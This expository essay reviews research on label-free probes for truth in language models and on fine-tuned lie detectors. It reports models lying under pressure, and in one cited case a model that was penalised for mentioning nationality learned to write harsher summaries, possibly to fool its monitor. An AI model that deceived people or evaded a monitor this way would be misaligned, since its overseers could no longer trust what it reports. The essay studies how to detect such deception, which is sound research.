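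In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can have zero loss for any labelling of the questions with 1s and 0s, even a random one. The probe only has to output a question's label for the "Yes" version and one minus that label for the "No" version. The proof doesn't show that a simple probe could read every such labelling from a real model, or that training would find it. But it does mean that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found the truth.

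### Burns's plan for picking out the truth

In a 2022 essay about contrast-consistent search, Burns expected that several ways of labelling statements true or false might pass the method's consistency test. Burns guessed that the models of the time represented only something like what a human would say is true, but thought a later model that knew more than people might also represent what is actually true. Burns proposed ways to find that representation.

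When a prompt lists extremely hard questions with correct answers, a good enough predictor should continue with correct answers, if it knows them. Burns argued that it would therefore have to represent whether the text so far is true. This extends Burns's usefulness argument to facts that no human knows. But nobody who knew such facts wrote any of the training text. Burns thought a suitable prompt, or a change in training, could make a model treat an author who knows them as possible.

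The plan also requires a model to have few truth-like features, meaning features that take opposite values for a statement and its negation. Burns thought it would often be useful for a model to track whether a statement is true and whether a human would believe it, but not whether Bill Gates would, unless the prompt mentioned him. Researchers could find the features one at a time, requiring each new one to be uncorrelated with those already found. Even with 1,024 features, ten bits of information would be enough to pick out the right one.

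Researchers could get those bits by asking questions that no human can answer, an idea Burns credits to Beth Barnes. On such questions, a feature for what a human would say should stay near 50%, while a feature for what the model knows should give confident answers. A reader objected that people are sometimes confident and wrong, for example when someone has deceived them. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion.

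That test works for ordinary people, but a model can also simulate more unusual authors. For example, astrologers are confident about next year's harvest, so a feature that represents what astrologers believe would pass the test even though its answers are worthless.

A simulated liar is a harder case, because a model might represent what a deceitful AI would say, and that AI could be as confident and well informed as an honest one. Suppose researchers have two sets of answers and know that one is honest and the other is the liar's. The liar lies exactly where the two sets disagree. Burns hypothesizes that lying is deliberate, so the liar's representations should contain information about when it is lying. Researchers could try to predict the disagreements from the representations behind each set. The set whose representations gave better predictions would be the liar's.

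Burns's proposal, like the argument about predicting liars, assumes that a deceiver keeps track of the truth as well as the false story. It wouldn't work for a deceiver like the car dealer who pastes "accident-free" into every listing. It could also fail for unplanned lies. In Luikham's experiments, described earlier, a probe could barely predict spontaneous deception just before the answer began. And an honest system that understood liars well might represent their lies as clearly as a deceptive system represents its own. We have found no direct test of the proposal.

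### One truth direction or very many

A commenter who had also worked on the problem thought that the important issue was how simply a model represents truth, not whether researchers use labels. A model trained to predict text uses its knowledge to produce the answer that minimizes its loss. When the text imitates an eighteenth-century doctor, for example, the lowest-loss answer is that mercury works. A probe can easily recover the truth only if reporting it is a simpler computation than producing the lowest-loss answer.

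The commenter thought it more likely than not that truth would be simpler, at least for some time after models surpassed people. Burns put the chance of being right about future models at 75–80%, largely because researchers could adjust a model's prompt or training if necessary. He expected future models to represent truth much as current ones represent the sentiment of a film review. The two disagreed more about the evidence than about the odds. The commenter pointed out that a model about to answer a question should already represent something close to its answer. A probe that only matches the model's own accuracy may have found just that representation.

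Another reader asked whether training would favor truth over consistency with the worldview of the most accurate authors. This is the objection about belief again, applied to a well-informed author instead of a typical one. Burns agreed that training probably wouldn't favor truth in many settings, but thought that truth would improve predictions in at least some.

Another objection is that the number of truth-like features could be enormous. Suppose a model stores facts in groups, such as claims about climate change or claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. Each group has its own dimension in the activations, with +1 for a statement and −1 for its negation. A probe can keep or flip the sign of each group and still give every statement and its negation opposite values. Ten groups already allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such probes, the number Burns used as a pessimistic example. Three hundred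 groups allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The reader who raised this objection thought real models probably work somewhat like this. A model that learned to use truth late in training could combine the groups it already had instead of building a new mechanism. Someone replied that a model can't contain exponentially many features, because its number of parameters limits how much it can store. But the model in the example stores only 300 features. These combine into a huge number of directions, and a label-free search has to look through those directions.

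One reliable answer per group would settle which of its sides is true and which is false, so three hundred well-chosen labels would be enough in this simplified case. However, nobody could label a group that contained only facts unknown to people.

### What label-free probes found

Farquhar and colleagues tested which labelling such methods find. They wrote prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative, then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Two standard statistical methods for finding groups in data sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did contrast-consistent search in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting points.

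A more realistic version added a sentence saying that Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the reviews' actual sentiment. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the probes had found a representation of Alice's belief. A probe could get the same result by checking whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

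In another experiment, Alice was more like a liar. She had to name the topic of a text, and according to the examples in the prompt, she always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt left out her answer for the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search predicted the wrong answer she would give, and the rest predicted the correct topic. The other methods mostly found the correct topic. So the search could find either labelling in the activations, depending on its random starting point.

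Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. They also suspected that models have many truth-like features, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Their evidence for this was weaker, since when they looked for probes that had found a political group's mistaken beliefs, they mostly got inconsistent and inaccurate ones.

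These results date from 2023, and label-free methods have improved since. In *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, report a method that is competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, checking mathematics and judging helpfulness. They also used it to train a chat assistant that outperformed one trained in a similar way with human supervision. The result on misconceptions is encouraging because it suggests that the method doesn't simply pick the popular answer. But experts know the right answers to those questions, so the test can't distinguish a model's knowledge of the truth from its knowledge of what experts believe.

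### Testing a lie detector

Researchers still need labelled examples to test a method that was trained without labels. Recent work on lie detectors shows how hard these examples are to get.

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They generally asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. For example, a model that had correctly said a celebrity was convicted might deny it when playing the family's publicist. GPT-5 then checked the labels against full information about each case and changed about a quarter of them.

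Gemma 3 models were fine-tuned to answer whether they had lied. The results were measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen truthful answer, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning | The types used for training | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning | The types used for training | 0.95 |
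| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning | New types | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B, simply asked | Various types | 0.98–0.99 |

Training detectors on a wider mix of lies didn't help with new types of lies. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike, such as denying the ability to draw with text characters and playing chess badly on purpose. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest the detectors had learned the surface features of each setting.

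The largest model's high scores show that asking a model can work very well, but not that it reveals hidden knowledge. In some settings the prompt contained an instruction to lie, so anyone who read it could spot the lie. Models were better at judging a transcript presented as another AI's than at reporting their own lies. This result fits poorly with Burns's hypothesis that a liar's representations are the best guide to its lies, although answers to questions are only indirect evidence about representations.

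Some of the labelled lies may not have been lies. A model that picks an answer because a star is printed beside it, then gives another reason, may have no access to the real cause of its choice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes a related distinction between reflexive and strategic deception, with the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical.

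The same paper describes a model whose developers rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to summarise the other applicants' files in more critical language. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Until researchers know which, they can't say whether a detector of strategic deception should flag the behaviour.

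### What training on lies adds

Lies make it useful for a model to represent what an author believes separately from what the text asserts. The representation of belief can then be a better target for a label-free probe than the assertion.

Suppose researchers test three perfect probes on 100 statements by different authors. One probe reads what the statement asserts, another what its author believes, and the third what is true. Of the statements, 80 are honest and correct, 15 are lies by people who know the facts, and 5 are honest mistakes. The table shows how often each probe's output would match the facts.

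| Statements in the test | Probe for the assertion | Probe for the author's belief | Probe for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest statements only (85) | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| Correct honest statements and lies (95) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| All 100 | 80% | 95% | 100% |

Researchers who tested a probe on well-informed liars alone could get a perfect score from a probe that read only the liars' beliefs.

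Deceptive text also makes the search harder in one respect. A model that predicts a liar well has two consistent sets of answers to represent, the liar's story and the liar's beliefs, while a model predicting a sincere author needs only one. A label-free method could return either set. In the film review experiment, the opinion stated in the prompt was more prominent than the correct answer, and training on lies does not guarantee that the liar's beliefs will be more prominent than the story.

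So deceptive text is more help in working out whether a useful representation exists than in recognising it. Researchers could use known lies to narrow the candidates, by discarding any that match what the liar says. The role-play results described earlier suggest that this is feasible for well-known facts, since a truth probe mostly didn't reproduce the character's errors. But this wouldn't rule out a representation of what the liar believes, which may differ from the truth.

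### The limit set by what deceivers know

Deceivers can hide only what they know or believe. The quack can hide that his pills are chalk, but he can't hide that mercury doesn't cure syphilis, because he doesn't know it. Mercury's real effects might still influence what he writes, for example if he has to explain why so many customers die. But a model could also learn about those deaths from honest doctors' case notes, and the quack's deceit doesn't make them more useful to represent.

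For the same reason, deceptive text gives a model no direct reward for representing truths that no human knows. When people pretend to know the answer to a question that nobody can answer, they are hiding their ignorance, like the bluffing player in The Chameleon. A model that detected the pretense would learn only that they didn't know. Burns's plan for identifying a model's own knowledge depends most on questions that no human can answer, and deceptive text helps least with those questions.

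This limit is higher than public knowledge. Generals know casualty figures that newspapers don't print, and manufacturers know about defects that customers haven't noticed. A model that could infer many such secrets would know more than any one person, and might even combine them into something new. Suppose a seller hides that her car's frame was straightened, and the manufacturer hides that straightened frames of that model tend to crack. Someone who knew both facts could conclude that the car is dangerous, although neither deceiver knows that. Drawing that conclusion wouldn't help a model predict what either deceiver writes, but it might help it predict a later accident report.

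Training a model to predict text about later events can reward knowledge that nobody had at the time. Burns imagined a model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates and becomes good at predicting future news. Such a model would need knowledge about the world that people don't yet have. The reward would come from matching what journalists later report, whether or not anyone had lied about the events.

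### Whether the machinery carries over

A defender of the argument could accept this limit on the direct reward and still hope that training helps indirectly. To predict what liars write, a model may learn a general method for working out what is true when the text is false. It could then apply that method to questions no author could answer, just as someone who learns arithmetic from solved problems can solve new ones.

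The most relevant evidence is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), which tested probes on models trained to give something other than the truth in some contexts. Probes on the models' middle layers, trained with or without labels, generalized well from easy examples to hard ones. They also generalized from cases where a model was truthful to cases where it was not. The models therefore seemed to represent the right answer independently of what they were about to output.

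That supports the hope, since a probe could carry over from easy questions to hard ones only if the model represented the answers to both similarly. However, the researchers needed to know the answers to the hard questions to score the probes, so even those questions were within human knowledge. The experiment also started with models that already had the relevant knowledge, so it doesn't show that predicting liars produced the representation.

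By contrast, Hopkins and colleagues found that training lie detectors on some lies helped little with detecting others. But a lie detector has to recognise lying, which can take many forms, whereas a truth probe only has to identify whether a claim is true. Their results therefore show the risk of training detectors on a few kinds of example, but aren't direct evidence that representations of truth don't generalize.

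If a model has a single direction for truth, researchers could identify it using facts that people know and then read it for facts that people don't. If the model has a separate direction for each group of facts, learning which end means "true" for facts about used cars would not help them read a group that no human understands. A model might also know something without connecting it to language. Burns mentions MuZero, a game-playing program whose superhuman concepts have no link to sentences, and worries that a language model may not routinely compute whether a sentence is true when the model knows more than people do.

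Researchers could test a probe on questions that are open now but will be answered soon, and score it once the answers are known. One reader of Burns's essay suggested collecting open scientific claims, recording how a probe classifies them, and waiting for the results. To test the argument about liars, researchers could train two models that differ only in how much deceptive text they learn from, and compare their probes on the same claims. They should also record experts' predictions before the results arrive. A probe that tracked only expert opinion would be right whenever the experts were, so the informative cases would be those where the probe and the experts disagree.
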